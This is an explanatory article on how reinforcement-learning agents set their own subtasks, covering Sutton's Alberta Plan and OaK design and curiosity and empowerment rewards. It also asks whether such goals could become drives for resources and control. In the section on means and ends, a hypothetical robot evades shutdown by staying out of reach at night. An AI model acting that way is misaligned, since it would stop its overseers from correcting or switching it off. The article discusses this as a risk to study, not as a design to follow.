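# Self-set subgoals and intrinsic motivation in reinforcement-learning agents, and whether they would become drives for resources and control

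## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Its designers build it to collect as much reward as it can over time. People usually also choose the tasks it practises, but some researchers hope to reach general AI with agents that learn from their own experience and set themselves smaller problems. In some designs, the agents also reward themselves for finding something new or for gaining influence over their surroundings. Researchers disagree about whether such agents would come to seek resources and control, and much of the disagreement is about what it means for an agent to have a goal of its own.

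### Reward, value and planning

Suppose a household robot starts work in a flat with four untidy rooms. Every minute it receives a reward equal to the number of rooms that are tidy at that moment, so 0 at the start and 4 once it has finished. In this set-up, only the reward makes one outcome better than another. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), a research programme from the University of Alberta, likewise describes the reward as defining the agent's "ultimate goal", which is to maximise total reward over time.

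The robot learns only from its observations, actions and rewards. It never sees the whole flat at once, so it keeps a running summary of its past experience, called the state. The state consists of features, each a single number. For example, one feature might be high when the kitchen door is open. A designer can supply the features, or the robot can build them itself.

The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action from the state. The value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward follows from a situation. Reward and value can differ greatly. Suppose tidying a room takes ten minutes, the battery has ten minutes of charge left, and going to the dock and charging fully also takes ten minutes. If the robot tidies a room first, its battery runs out, and it earns 1 a minute for the remaining fifty minutes of the hour, or 50. If it charges first, it finishes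 the four rooms at minutes 20, 30, 40 and 50, which earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 by the end of the hour, or 100 in total. At minute 10, the fully charged robot has earned nothing, but its situation has twice the value of having a clean kitchen and an empty battery.

The value of a state *s* over the next *n* steps is *v*(*s*) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ], where the Rs are the coming rewards and E is the average over everything that might happen after *s* if the robot follows its present policy. A robot that runs forever has no last step, so the sum would grow without end. For that case, Sutton and colleagues plan to use the average reward per step and to measure a state's value by how far it puts the robot ahead of that average.

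The robot could learn to charge in time by repeatedly running out of battery. It could also learn a model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. To plan, the robot uses the model to predict the results of various actions, scores those results with the value function, and adjusts its policy accordingly. In the Alberta design, planning runs continuously in the background while the policy controls the robot.

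An hour of tidying takes many thousands of motor commands, too many to plan one at a time. The robot can instead plan with options. An option is a learned way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "go to the dock and stay until the battery is full". The model can then predict where the robot will be when an option ends and how much reward it will have collected along the way. With suitable options, a plan for the whole hour has only five steps.

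An agent that sets its own goals decides for itself which options are worth learning. The Alberta researchers prefer this to having a designer list them, because they think methods that rely on human input stop improving as computing power grows. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton also argued that nobody can say beforehand what the right abstractions are, because that depends on the world the agent finds itself in. His colleague Javed compared these abstractions to the private vocabulary of elite athletes, who have names for some very specific moves and no names for others. If Sutton is right, reading the agent's code will not reveal which goals it will set itself.

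### What "its own goal" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things.

The mildest form is a subtask that the agent uses for planning. Our robot learns that the kitchen-door feature matters for its predictions, so it sets itself the problem of getting that feature high, without anyone specifying that goal. It practises until it has an option for opening the door, learns what the option leads to, and can then use it when planning. In the Alberta design, the subtask's formula still counts the ordinary reward along the way, and the agent eventually discards an option that never proves useful in planning, along with the subtask behind it. Sutton and colleagues do let their agent hold several policies at once, though, some of which may maximise quantities other than reward. The primary policy, which sends actions to the motors, learns to maximise reward, but the robot also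 contains a component that became good at opening doors because that was its target.

With an intrinsic reward, a designer writes a formula that computes reward inside the agent, either in addition to the task reward or in place of it. A curiosity formula might reward a robot whenever its model predicts badly. An empowerment formula rewards it for being in a position where its actions can influence much of what it will later sense. The designer chooses the formula but doesn't choose what the agent will pursue under it. A robot with the curiosity formula may study the washing machine until it can predict what the machine does, then move on to the cat.

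An agent's final goal is whatever it pursues as an end in itself. Designers intend this to be the reward, but whether a trained agent actually pursues the reward is an empirical question. Suppose that for months the robot could only reach untidy rooms through doors it had opened, so opening doors reliably led to reward. Then the family gets a puppy, which wrecks any room with an open door. A robot that opened doors only as a means will stop once its model accounts for the puppy. If training has made open doors a final goal, even though no one specified that goal, the robot will keep opening them and its reward will fall.

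Resourcefulness would be better evidence than persistence that opening doors has become a goal for the robot, since a slow learner also keeps opening doors for a while out of habit. If the family fits a latch and the robot works out how to lift it, even though it tidies fewer rooms as a result, habit is a poor explanation.

Alberta-style agents add a complication because they never stop learning. Under the principle that Sutton and colleagues call temporal uniformity, there is no special training period, and the process that constructs the agent's subtasks runs on every time step. The reward would therefore constantly correct a stray goal, but a new one could form at any time, and there would never be a finished version of the agent to examine before deployment.

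### Means, ends and convergence

Hardly anyone worries about a robot that practises opening doors or is curious about washing machines. The dispute is about whether such subgoals and curiosity could turn into drives for resources and control, which could happen in two ways.

Self-set goals could lead to a drive for resources or control by two routes. In the first, the agent starts pursuing a target as a subtask, or because an intrinsic reward made it attractive, and ends up pursuing it for its own sake. The second route needs no new final goal. A robot whose only goal is tidy rooms may learn that the family switches it off at night, that it can't tidy without power, and that it collects more reward if it stays out of reach at bedtime. Its goal is still harmless, but its means of pursuing that goal are not. The first route depends on how learning changes a target over time, and the second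 on how well the agent plans and what its plans can affect, so evidence about one is little help in judging the other.

Empowerment rewards don't fit this picture well. If a designer rewards the robot for influence over its surroundings, a kind of control is part of what it maximises from the start, so it doesn't have to develop a drive for control later. It is unclear how far such an agent would pursue that control.

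An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only as a means to something else. For example, a robot that waters plants needs to charge its battery, and it would still need to if its job were guarding the front door. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other tendencies, "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, would help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

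In everyday speech, a drive is a motive in its own right, like hunger. Omohundro used the word for a tendency that will be present by default, and such a tendency can come from planning alone. An agent could seek money or computing power only as a means to another goal, as a traveller buys a plane ticket to get somewhere, and it would stop seeking them once they were no longer useful. The question of whether self-set goals would become drives for resources and control is therefore two questions. An agent might seek resources as a means to its other goals, or it might come to want them for their own sake.

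Nobody disputes that the charging robot is a small-scale example of convergence. People disagree about how far convergence extends beyond batteries, to money, computers and power over people. Some think self-set subtasks stay subordinate to the reward, because the reward determines which of them the agent keeps. Others reply that this is not reassuring, since competent pursuit of almost any goal, including the reward, leads towards resources and control. A third group thinks the general arguments are of little use for predicting what any particular trained agent will do.

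### Who is building such agents

The design that relies most explicitly on self-set subtasks is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. It comes from Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. The Alberta Plan sets out twelve steps for the five to ten years after 2022, and OaK is the eleventh. The early steps deal with learning that can continue indefinitely without breaking down. Subtasks and options first appear in the tenth. In OaK, the agent also keeps assessing its features, subtasks, options and models, and replaces those that are not useful enough to keep.

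*The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's summary of a 2025 talk, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes three special features of the design. All its components learn continually. Each learned weight has its own step size, which controls how fast the weight changes and is itself learned. And the agent keeps creating abstractions, moving from a new feature to a subtask, an option, a model of the option, and planning with that model. The design is a proposal, which the subtitle calls a "vision of superintelligence from experience".

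University groups have worked on the plan, and Golob (2023), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, reported that Sutton would launch a non-profit in October 2023 to pursue it as open-source research. The newest organization working on the plan is a company, Oak Lab. On 13 July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced that they had left Keen Technologies, the AI firm of the game developer John Carmack, to found it. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton as calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and reports his view that they need a thorough reworking. Oak Lab is in Toronto, and its long-term goal, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time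 on 20 watts.

That is roughly the power of a human brain, and it is a long way off. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed conceded that just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts with present memory, and he spoke of a timeline of five to ten years. The founders are first aiming for continual deep learning, an early step of the plan, which Sutton hopes to solve in the next couple of years. Agents that set their own subtasks at any scale would presumably come after that.

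As of early October 2026, no one has publicly demonstrated a complete OaK agent. In the same interview, Sutton said the architecture would be implemented "if everything goes right". He also said that the field has no instance of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, but added that somebody would probably find a counterexample. Javed narrowed the claim to models with abstractions that the agent discovered for itself. Founders talking to venture capitalists have good reason to advertise a working prototype, so the fact that they didn't mention one is some evidence that they don't have one.

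A survey from this month, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. In it, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties they would like to see in an agent that learns throughout one unbroken lifetime. OaK would need several of them, such as skills learned before any reward makes them useful, a world model that the agent keeps revising, and plans assembled from reusable parts. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten. An OaK agent could exist without some of these properties, because the list is broader than OaK's requirements and the survey doesn't claim that every item is necessary. But the abilities mostly exist in separate systems and have been tested separately.

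The evidence on what such agents would do is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from small experiments on single parts of the design, agents that received curiosity or empowerment rewards in games and simulations, theorems about idealised agents, and language models that companies trained partly by reinforcement learning. The language models are by far the most capable of these systems, but in one respect they are the least like OaK, because their weights normally stay fixed during use. A habit left by training therefore stays until someone retrains the model. In an OaK agent, the reward would keep modifying the habit, and new habits could form at any time, so applying a finding about one kind of system to the other requires a further argument.

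## How agents in the Alberta Plan create their own subtasks

In the tenth and eleventh steps of the Alberta Plan, an agent ranks its own features and turns the highest-ranked ones into goals. Sutton and colleagues call the process that leads from such a goal to planning the STOMP progression, short for SubTask, Option, Model and Planning.

Those four steps go back to the 1999 paper that introduced options. A newer view concerns which subtasks are worth posing. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) worked it out in detail in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and tested it in small simulated worlds.

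### Building and ranking features

The agent makes new features by combining the ones it has. The household robot might combine "the kitchen light is on" with "there are voices in the kitchen" to get a feature that is high when the family is cooking. It can't keep every combination, because each feature takes up memory and takes experience to evaluate. Sutton and colleagues therefore expect some form of generate and test, in which the agent proposes promising features, tests them, and replaces the worst. They leave open how to construct new features and when to give up on old ones.

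In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton explained why he doesn't leave this job to the ordinary training of neural networks. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts each one to reduce the error. The random start supplies variety, but training gradually uses it up, so a network that has learned for a long time has little left to build anything new from. His group's remedy is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training then tests whether each new unit is useful.

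The ranking of features determines which ones become goals. In the plan, a feature's rank depends on how much it helps with learning and planning, so the results of planning change the ranking, which changes the subtasks, which then change later planning. Sutton and colleagues give no formula for this. They also concede that there may be no fully satisfactory way to handle planning's influence on the ranking until the agent has options, although the agent needs the ranking to decide which options to learn.

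### Posing a subtask

To state a subtask exactly, the Alberta researchers use a general value function, which widens the ordinary value function in three ways. It can add up any signal, called the cumulant, instead of the reward. The adding-up can stop before the task is over. And when it stops, there is a final payment, the stopping value, which depends on the state the agent has reached. If the agent stops after *K* steps, it tries to maximise

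E[*C*₁ + γ*C*₂ + … + γ^(*K*−1)*C*_K + γ^(*K*−1)*z*(*S*_K)]

where the *C*s are the cumulants, *z* is the stopping value and *S*_K is the state in which the agent stops. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes an amount count for less with every step of delay. Choosing the cumulant and the stopping value poses the subtask. The solution is the policy and stopping rule that bring in the most, and together they form an option.

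The formula can express almost any goal. If the cumulant is −1 on every step and the agent may stop only at the door, the solution is the shortest path to the door. If the cumulant is the size of the agent's prediction errors, the subtask is a form of curiosity. Sutton and colleagues recommend a small subset, which they call reward-respecting subtasks. In these, the cumulant is the ordinary reward, and the stopping value is close, but not identical, to the agent's usual estimate of how good a state is. If the two were identical, the subtask would repeat the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing.

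The subtasks in the Alberta Plan differ from the main task in how much they value one feature. The agent estimates the value of a state *s* as a weighted sum of its features, **w**·**x**(*s*), where *x*_i(*s*) is the size of feature *i* and *w*_i is its weight, meaning how much the feature currently adds to the estimate. The stopping value for the subtask of attaining feature *i* is

*z*_i(*s*) = **w**·**x**(*s*) − *w*_i *x*_i(*s*) + *b*_i *x*_i(*s*)

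where *b*_i, the bonus weight, is one of the highest values that *w*_i has had. The formula removes the feature's present contribution and substitutes an optimistic one.

Suppose the open kitchen door has a weight of 2 but once had a weight of 9, and the battery level has a weight of 5. With the door open and the battery at 60 per cent, the robot values its situation at 2 + 3 = 5. The stopping value for the door subtask replaces the door's current weight with its earlier one, which gives 5 − 2 + 9 = 12. If the battery is flat when the door is open, the stopping value is 9. The robot therefore has a reason to finish the subtask with some charge left, even though the subtask is about the door.

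### Why a feature's worth has to vary

A feature makes a useful subtask only if its weight is sometimes high and sometimes low. Suppose standing on the hall rug always adds 0.2 to the robot's estimates. The robot learns that weight once, and planning never has to change it. Subtasks in this design exist only to help with planning, so a rug subtask would be wasted effort.

The kitchen door's weight might be almost zero while the family is on holiday and 9 when they are at home and cooking. If the robot started learning to open the door only when they came back, it would lose reward while it practised. If it uses the old high weight as a bonus, it can learn the option while they are away and have both the option and its model ready when the door's weight rises again.

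This works only if the consequences of the robot's actions change less than their value does. A door handle works the same way in August as in September, even if the robot has no reason to enter the kitchen in August. Sutton and colleagues state this assumption and give chess as an example, because the rules never change but a player can only estimate the value of almost any position. If door handles changed as often as the family's habits, old options would be much less useful.

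In the Alberta Plan, the agent chooses its highest-ranked features without separately testing whether their weights vary. A feature that is always valuable could therefore rank high for learning but make a useless subtask, unless the ranking formula accounted for whether the weights varied.

### How the size of the bonus changes the goal

The bonus weight determines how much reward the agent will give up to attain the feature. In an invented example, a robot can reach a door in 4 steps, the first 3 of which give a reward of -1 each, or in 10 steps that all give a reward of 0. The discount is 0.99. The door feature is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, and no other feature matters, so the stopping value at the door equals the bonus weight *b*.

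On the short route, the robot pays 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 ≈ 2.97 and collects 0.99³*b* ≈ 0.970*b*. On the long route, it pays nothing and collects 0.99⁹*b* ≈ 0.914*b*. (The exponents are one less than the number of steps because the formula discounts the stopping value by *K* − 1 steps.)

| Bonus weight | Short, costly route | Long, free route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | 0.91 | Free |
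| 10 | 6.73 | 9.14 | Free |
| 100 | 94.06 | 91.35 | Costly |

The faster route, which loses 3 in reward, is better once the bonus *b* exceeds 2.97/0.0568, or about 52. Both subtasks count the reward in full, but with a bonus of 100, the gain from arriving six steps sooner outweighs that loss.

That result depends on the discount. Without one, the robot would collect the whole bonus on either route, so it would choose the longer route, which loses no reward, however large the bonus was. The later steps of the Alberta Plan replace discounting with the average reward. If the robot subtracts its average reward from the reward at every step, the longer route's six extra steps lower its total by six times that average, and the shorter route is better when the average is above 0.5 per step. The bonus again makes no difference to the choice. The bonus would still matter if every route lost reward,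 or if one route were less likely to reach the door, because a large enough bonus could then justify giving up reward to get it.

### Learning the option and its model

Once it has posed a subtask, the agent learns what to do in each state and how much value to expect from continuing. It stops as soon as the stopping value is at least as high as that estimate. It can therefore stop where the feature is not high, if the ordinary reward makes that worthwhile.

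The learning is off-policy, meaning that the agent learns about one way of behaving from experience produced by another. After each step, it updates the options for all its subtasks. It scales each update by the probability that the option would have taken that action, divided by the probability that the agent's actual behaviour would have. A robot that brushes against a door handle on its way to the charger can thus learn a little about opening doors.

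Next, the agent learns the option's model, which discounts its predictions for the time the option takes and gives only the average outcome. If the door option leaves the robot in the kitchen half the time and the hall the other half, the model predicts 0.5 for each location, which doesn't describe any real place in the flat. This doesn't harm planning as long as the value function is a weighted sum of features, because the value of the average outcome then equals the average of the outcomes' values.

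### Having an option is not using it

To plan, the agent repeatedly takes a state and asks which option, or which single action, would be best from there. In its simplest form, planning updates the estimated value *V*(*s*) of a state as follows:

*V*(*s*) ← max over *o* of [*r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *o*) *V*(*s*′)]

Here *r* is the reward the model predicts during option *o*, *p* is the discounted chance of ending in state *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of that state on the main task. The bonus weight shaped the option during learning, but it doesn't appear in the formula because the planner evaluates the option by the main reward.

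In the example with two routes, suppose the robot learned its door option with a bonus of 100, so that the option takes the costly route, and that the door is currently worth 2 on the main task. The planner scores the option at −2.97 + 0.99⁴ × 2 ≈ −1.05. It scores the free route at 0.99¹⁰ × 2 ≈ 1.81 and prefers it. The costly option would win only if the door were worth about 53 on the main task. (That is slightly more than 52 because the model discounts the door's value by one step more than the subtask does.)

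The agent also doesn't have to follow an option until it ends. When Sutton and colleagues measured how well their planner's decisions worked, they had the agent compare all its options and actions in every state. If an option came out best, the agent took the one action that option would take there, then compared again. Such an agent drops an option partway through if another option or action now has a higher expected reward.

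The planner chooses the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which favours those that happen to be too high. In the larger of the researchers' two experiments, some estimates exceeded the highest attainable value, and they think this bias is the likely reason. A planner could therefore choose an option that earns less main reward than predicted.

The researchers also suggest extending planning to the subtasks, so that the agent could improve its door option by planning as well as by trial and error. Some of its planning would then serve the door bonus, though the choice of whether to use the option would still depend on the main reward.

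### The two-room experiment

Sutton and colleagues first tried the method in a simulated world of 72 squares, divided into two rooms connected by a single hallway square. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A grey field lies between the start and the hallway. Each step in the field gives a reward of −1, and all other steps give 0. With a discount of 0.99, the best route goes around the field and has a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

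The researchers chose the hallway as the feature to attain. The agent picked each of its four moves with equal probability and learned the option from that experience. With a bonus weight of 1, the option led the agent around the grey field. From most of the second room's squares near the hallway, it led the agent back to the hallway, but close to the goal it led to the goal instead, because the reward there was worth more than the bonus.

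The agent then learned models of this option and of its four moves during 50,000 random steps, although about 20,000 were enough for near-optimal planning. For comparison, the researchers gave another planner an option that took the shortest path to the hallway and ignored the reward. Every planner eventually found the best route. Compared with a planner that had only the four moves, the one with the reward-respecting option needed far fewer look-aheads (evaluations of one option or move from one state), while the one with the shortest-path option needed more.

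A useless option slows planning because the planner has to evaluate it in every state, doing five look-aheads instead of four. The reward-respecting option added the same overhead but still made planning faster overall. The shortest-path option is rarely part of a good plan because it crosses the grey field.

The researchers then varied the bonus weight.

| Bonus weight | Route the option learned | Planning with it |
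|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Around the grey field, then more towards the goal than the hallway | Fastest at first, slower later |
| 1 | Around the grey field to the hallway | Much faster than with moves alone |
| 10 | Between the roundabout and the shortest route | Kept much of the advantage |
| 100 | Shortest path to the hallway, through the grey field | About as slow as with the shortest-path option |

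With a bonus of 100, the subtask still counts every lost point of reward, so it meets the definition of a reward-respecting subtask, but the agent behaves almost as if the subtask ignored the reward. How far a subtask respects the reward in practice therefore depends on the size of its bonus.

In the full design, the bonus is supposed to come from the feature's own history, which should keep the bonus in proportion to what the feature has been worth on the main task. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers set all four bonuses by hand. A learning error could also inflate the bonus. If an error briefly pushed a weight to 100, a rule that always took the highest past value would keep the bonus at 100 long after the weight had recovered. Taking "one of" the highest values leaves room for a more cautious rule, but the paper doesn't specify one.

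### Four rooms and four kinds of option

The second experiment used four rooms with four hallway squares and made the agent's movements unreliable. A move went in the intended direction two times out of three and in each of the other directions one time out of nine. The researchers compared four ways of producing options and gave each resulting set to the same planner. In order of planning speed, from fastest to slowest, they were:

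1. Reward-respecting options for reaching each of the four hallways, with a bonus weight of 1.
2. Shortest-path options for reaching the same hallways.
3. Eigenoptions, which an agent learns from an intrinsic reward for moving along the main directions in which its environment extends. The layout of the rooms determines this reward, and the main reward plays no part in it.
4. Options from the option-critic method, which starts with random options and gradually adjusts them to increase the main reward, without posing any subtasks.

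Option-critic's last place is surprising because the method uses only the main reward. The agent had learned a near-optimal way to the goal, but its options were good only in the squares it usually visited, while the planner sampled squares from all over the world. In some runs, several of the options looked like random movement in most squares. The researchers acknowledge that these options might have done better with a planner that had a better way of choosing squares, so their low rank is weak evidence against the method in general. It does illustrate why a subtask needs its own stopping value, since the agent rarely developed four distinct and useful options without one.

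A planner with only the four moves began more slowly than the one with eigenoptions, then overtook it and finished slightly ahead of all the others. That lead may not be significant, because the measure was the planner's own estimate of the starting square's value. Either way, the options in this experiment sped up planning but didn't lead to a better final plan.

Both experiments support the claim that counting the reward makes an option more useful for planning, at least in worlds of this size. They provide less evidence about agents that set their own goals. The researchers picked the hallways, so no agent built or ranked a feature. The steps ran one after another, although a full agent would run them all at once. The rewards also stayed fixed, so no feature's worth rose and fell while the agent had an option ready. The case for preparing options in advance therefore depends on the argument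 about varying weights, which is plausible but which these experiments didn't test.

### Discarding what planning never uses

Step 11 turns this sequence into a cycle. When the agent discards an option that planning never uses, it poses a subtask for a feature that hasn't had one yet. The ranking of features also changes as the agent learns more.

Sutton and colleagues make the rule more exact by defining an option as useful if its model comes out best in the planner's comparison in at least one state and so affects the plan. That comparison uses the main reward, which is why some people expect self-set subtasks to remain subordinate to it. An option that leads through the grey field can be kept for as long as it is the best choice in some state.

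Sutton and colleagues write "eventually" but don't say how long the agent should wait before deleting an unused option. If it deletes them quickly, it loses options that it needs only rarely, such as one for leaving the flat during a fire, which would look useless for years. Deleting them slowly fills its memory with options that it will never need, and each one adds to the computation required for planning, as the shortest-path option did in the two-room world.

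Step 11 also introduces an "option keyboard", with one key for each subtask. The agent can press several keys at once, to different degrees, to form a chord. In one version, a chord blends options the agent has already learned separately. In another, a chord defines a new subtask, in which the agent still receives the usual rewards but is also rewarded at the end for all the chosen features together. For example, the robot could aim to have the door open and the lights off. Twenty on-off keys allow more than a million chords, so people could in principle read a list of the agent's basic subtasks, but it would be far from a complete list of the goals the agent might pursue.

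### What is still missing

Sutton has presented the whole cycle in several talks. In 2025, he divided it into eight parallel processes and assessed his progress on each. Some already seemed finished, and others would be if continual deep learning worked. He had many ideas but no specific proposal for a third group, and the rest looked easy but had to wait for the others.

The abstract for Sutton's May 2026 talk at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) gives the same outline. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that two large problems remain: building networks that can keep learning reliably, and generating new features from existing ones. Sutton said of reliable continual learning that "we don't have it yet" and gave this as the main reason he had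 no large-scale examples of OaK to show.

Conventional networks fail at continual learning because they may forget old knowledge when they learn something new, or gradually lose the ability to learn at all. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called forgetting "totally curable". He proposed using a separate step size for each weight, so that only the relevant weights would change much when the agent meets a new example. Continual backprop is meant to preserve the ability to learn. Sutton's claim about curing forgetting is a forecast, and he also said that the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years.

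Another gap is search control, the rule for deciding which states and options to think about next. The agent needs such a rule because it can't update every state on every step. In their 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues wanted search-control methods to judge how effective planning was and so influence which features become subtasks, but described the methods as "yet to be invented". The rule for discarding options therefore relies on a measure of usefulness that depends partly on an unsolved problem. If an option never wins a comparison, it may be useless, or the planner may never have considered it in the right state.

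### When does the agent practise?

An agent can learn an option only from experience that is relevant to it. In the two-room world, random wandering provided enough of this experience for the agent to learn how to reach the hallway, even though it never practised doing so on purpose. But a household robot that sent random commands to its motors would hardly ever turn a door handle.

The robot could get some practice if the planner chose a half-learned option whenever the option's model predicted enough main reward. The robot would then improve at opening doors as a by-product of tidying. But if an option still works badly, its model will usually predict bad results, so the planner will avoid it and the robot will have little chance to improve it. Some exploration in the robot's ordinary behaviour would help, although the robot is less likely to discover a skill by chance the more steps it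 requires.

Alternatively, a rule could sometimes let a subtask control the agent's behaviour so that the agent can practise it. Sutton's illustration in the MIT lecture looks most like this. According to The Tech, he showed a video of a baby going from one toy to the next and narrated the baby's questions about what it could do with each. The baby played with the toys without waiting for them to become useful. Sutton presented such play as a core part of intelligence that a general AI agent would need to replicate.

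The Alberta Plan contains no such rule. Step 9 has the word "exploration" in its title, but its text covers only the order in which planning should update states. The principle of temporal uniformity rules out special training periods, though it would allow a rule that ran on every step and occasionally selected a subtask for practice.

How much a self-set goal influences the agent's behaviour will depend on how the designers fill this gap. If the planner always decides, the door bonus can shape the robot's skills, but the robot will use them only when it expects them to earn main reward. If a practice rule can take over from the planner, the robot will spend part of its day opening doors because that is the subtask, and the size of the bonus will determine how much main reward it gives up to do so. With a bonus of 1, it would take the route to the door that loses no main reward, but with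 a bonus of 100, it would practise the route that does.

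## How curiosity and empowerment rewards work, and what they made agents do

An intrinsic reward is another way to get an agent to practise what the task doesn't yet pay for. Designers usually add it to the task reward, so that at each step the agent receives

*r* = *e* + β*i*

where *e* is the task reward, *i* is the intrinsic reward and β is a weight that the designer sets. If the designer leaves out *e*, the agent has nothing to pursue except *i*. Researchers have trained agents in this way to find out what the formula does by itself.

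A curiosity reward shrinks as the agent gets to know its surroundings, while an empowerment reward continues for as long as the agent keeps control over them. A curious agent might still seek control, but only to reach something new.

### Paying for surprise and novelty

The simplest curiosity formula rewards the agent for its model's mistakes. Suppose the household robot sees a cup, pushes it, and predicts what it will see next. Its intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the result:

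*i* = ‖*f*(*x*, *a*) − φ(*x*′)‖²

Here *x* is the current observation, *a* is the action and *x*′ is the next observation. φ turns an observation into features, and *f* is the model's prediction of those features. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used this formula as a special case of surprisal, which is −log *p* for an outcome the model assigned probability *p*. In bits, an outcome assigned probability 1/2 gives a reward of 1, and an outcome assigned probability 1/1000 gives a reward of about 10.

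A model makes most of its prediction errors in situations it has had little training on, so the robot gets more reward from unfamiliar things than from cups whose fall it can already predict.

The choice of φ affects what the agent is curious about. When Burda and colleagues used raw images, the agents did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the prediction error. A neural network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well as φ, and so did a network trained to guess which action the agent took from the views before and after it. The trained network has to represent whatever the agent's actions affect and can ignore the rest, so it makes the agent more curious about things it can influence. This effect is mild because the agent still loses interest in anything it can predict.

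An agent can also measure novelty by counting its visits to each state. Designers have used 1/*n* and 1/√*n* as the reward for a visit, where *n* is the number of visits to that state so far. An agent that visits one room a hundred times earns about 5.2 in total under 1/*n* and 18.6 under 1/√*n*, while one that visits a hundred rooms once each earns 100 under either rule.

Counting doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses two neural networks to estimate how familiar an image is. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for images the agent has seen. Its error is small on familiar images and large on new ones,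 so the squared error can serve as the reward. In a first test on handwritten digits, the researchers trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose.

### The noisy television

Some things stay unpredictable however long an agent studies them. A robot rewarded for prediction errors might therefore keep watching television static, because it can never predict the next frame.

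In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. Agents with the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, but in long runs some agents still came to reach the goal consistently, although the thought experiment predicts that the television would be irresistible.

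In that maze, the agent controlled the television, so it could produce surprises on demand without learning anything. Burda and colleagues saw no such problem in ordinary video games, but they warned that it can arise without real randomness. If the agent's model is too simple, or the agent sees too little of its surroundings, some prediction errors will never go away. For example, a robot whose model is too small to predict a cat's movements could keep watching the cat indefinitely.

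Random network distillation avoids part of the problem. The target network produces one fixed output for each image, which the predictor can in principle learn, so the prediction error doesn't depend on what the television will show next.

### Paying for progress

Another remedy is to reward improvement instead of error. The agent compares how badly its model predicted something before some practice and how badly it predicts the same thing afterwards, and the reward is the reduction. Researchers call this learning progress. Here are some invented figures for three things in the flat:

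| What the robot watches | Error last week | Error this week | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Washing machine | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Bare wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot is rewarded for prediction error, it watches the static, but if it is rewarded for progress, it studies the washing machine until its predictions stop improving, then looks for something else of middling difficulty. The idea of rewarding progress goes back to the early 1990s, but Burda and colleagues thought it took too much computation for large experiments, so they looked for substitutes that took less.

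Learning progress can also help an agent choose among goals. Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed agents that invent their own goals and produce the signals they use to learn to reach them. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An agent that learns to pursue many goals isn't autotelic if people supply them.

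These agents typically have a single policy that takes the goal as an extra input, so the same network can try to open the fridge or switch on a lamp. The agent picks a goal, attempts it, checks for itself whether it succeeded, and learns from the attempt. Suppose its success rate has risen from 20 to 45 per cent for opening the fridge, but has stayed at 98 per cent for the lamp and at zero for lifting the piano. An agent that chooses goals by learning progress will practise opening the fridge, because that is the only task it is getting better at.

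In the Alberta design, a subtask's bonus depends on how much a feature has been worth on the main task. An autotelic agent that chooses goals by learning progress ignores the main task, so it may practise something that will never earn any task reward. It does eventually stop choosing goals it has mastered. That is reassuring for a goal such as opening the fridge, but less so for one with no upper limit, such as "earn more money than last time", where the agent could go on improving for a very long time.

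### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

In the largest experiment with curiosity as the only reward, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated physical tasks and two mazes. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to measure what the agents had learned.

The researchers also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the task is. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive would score well without any curiosity. Without the signal, losing a life is "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

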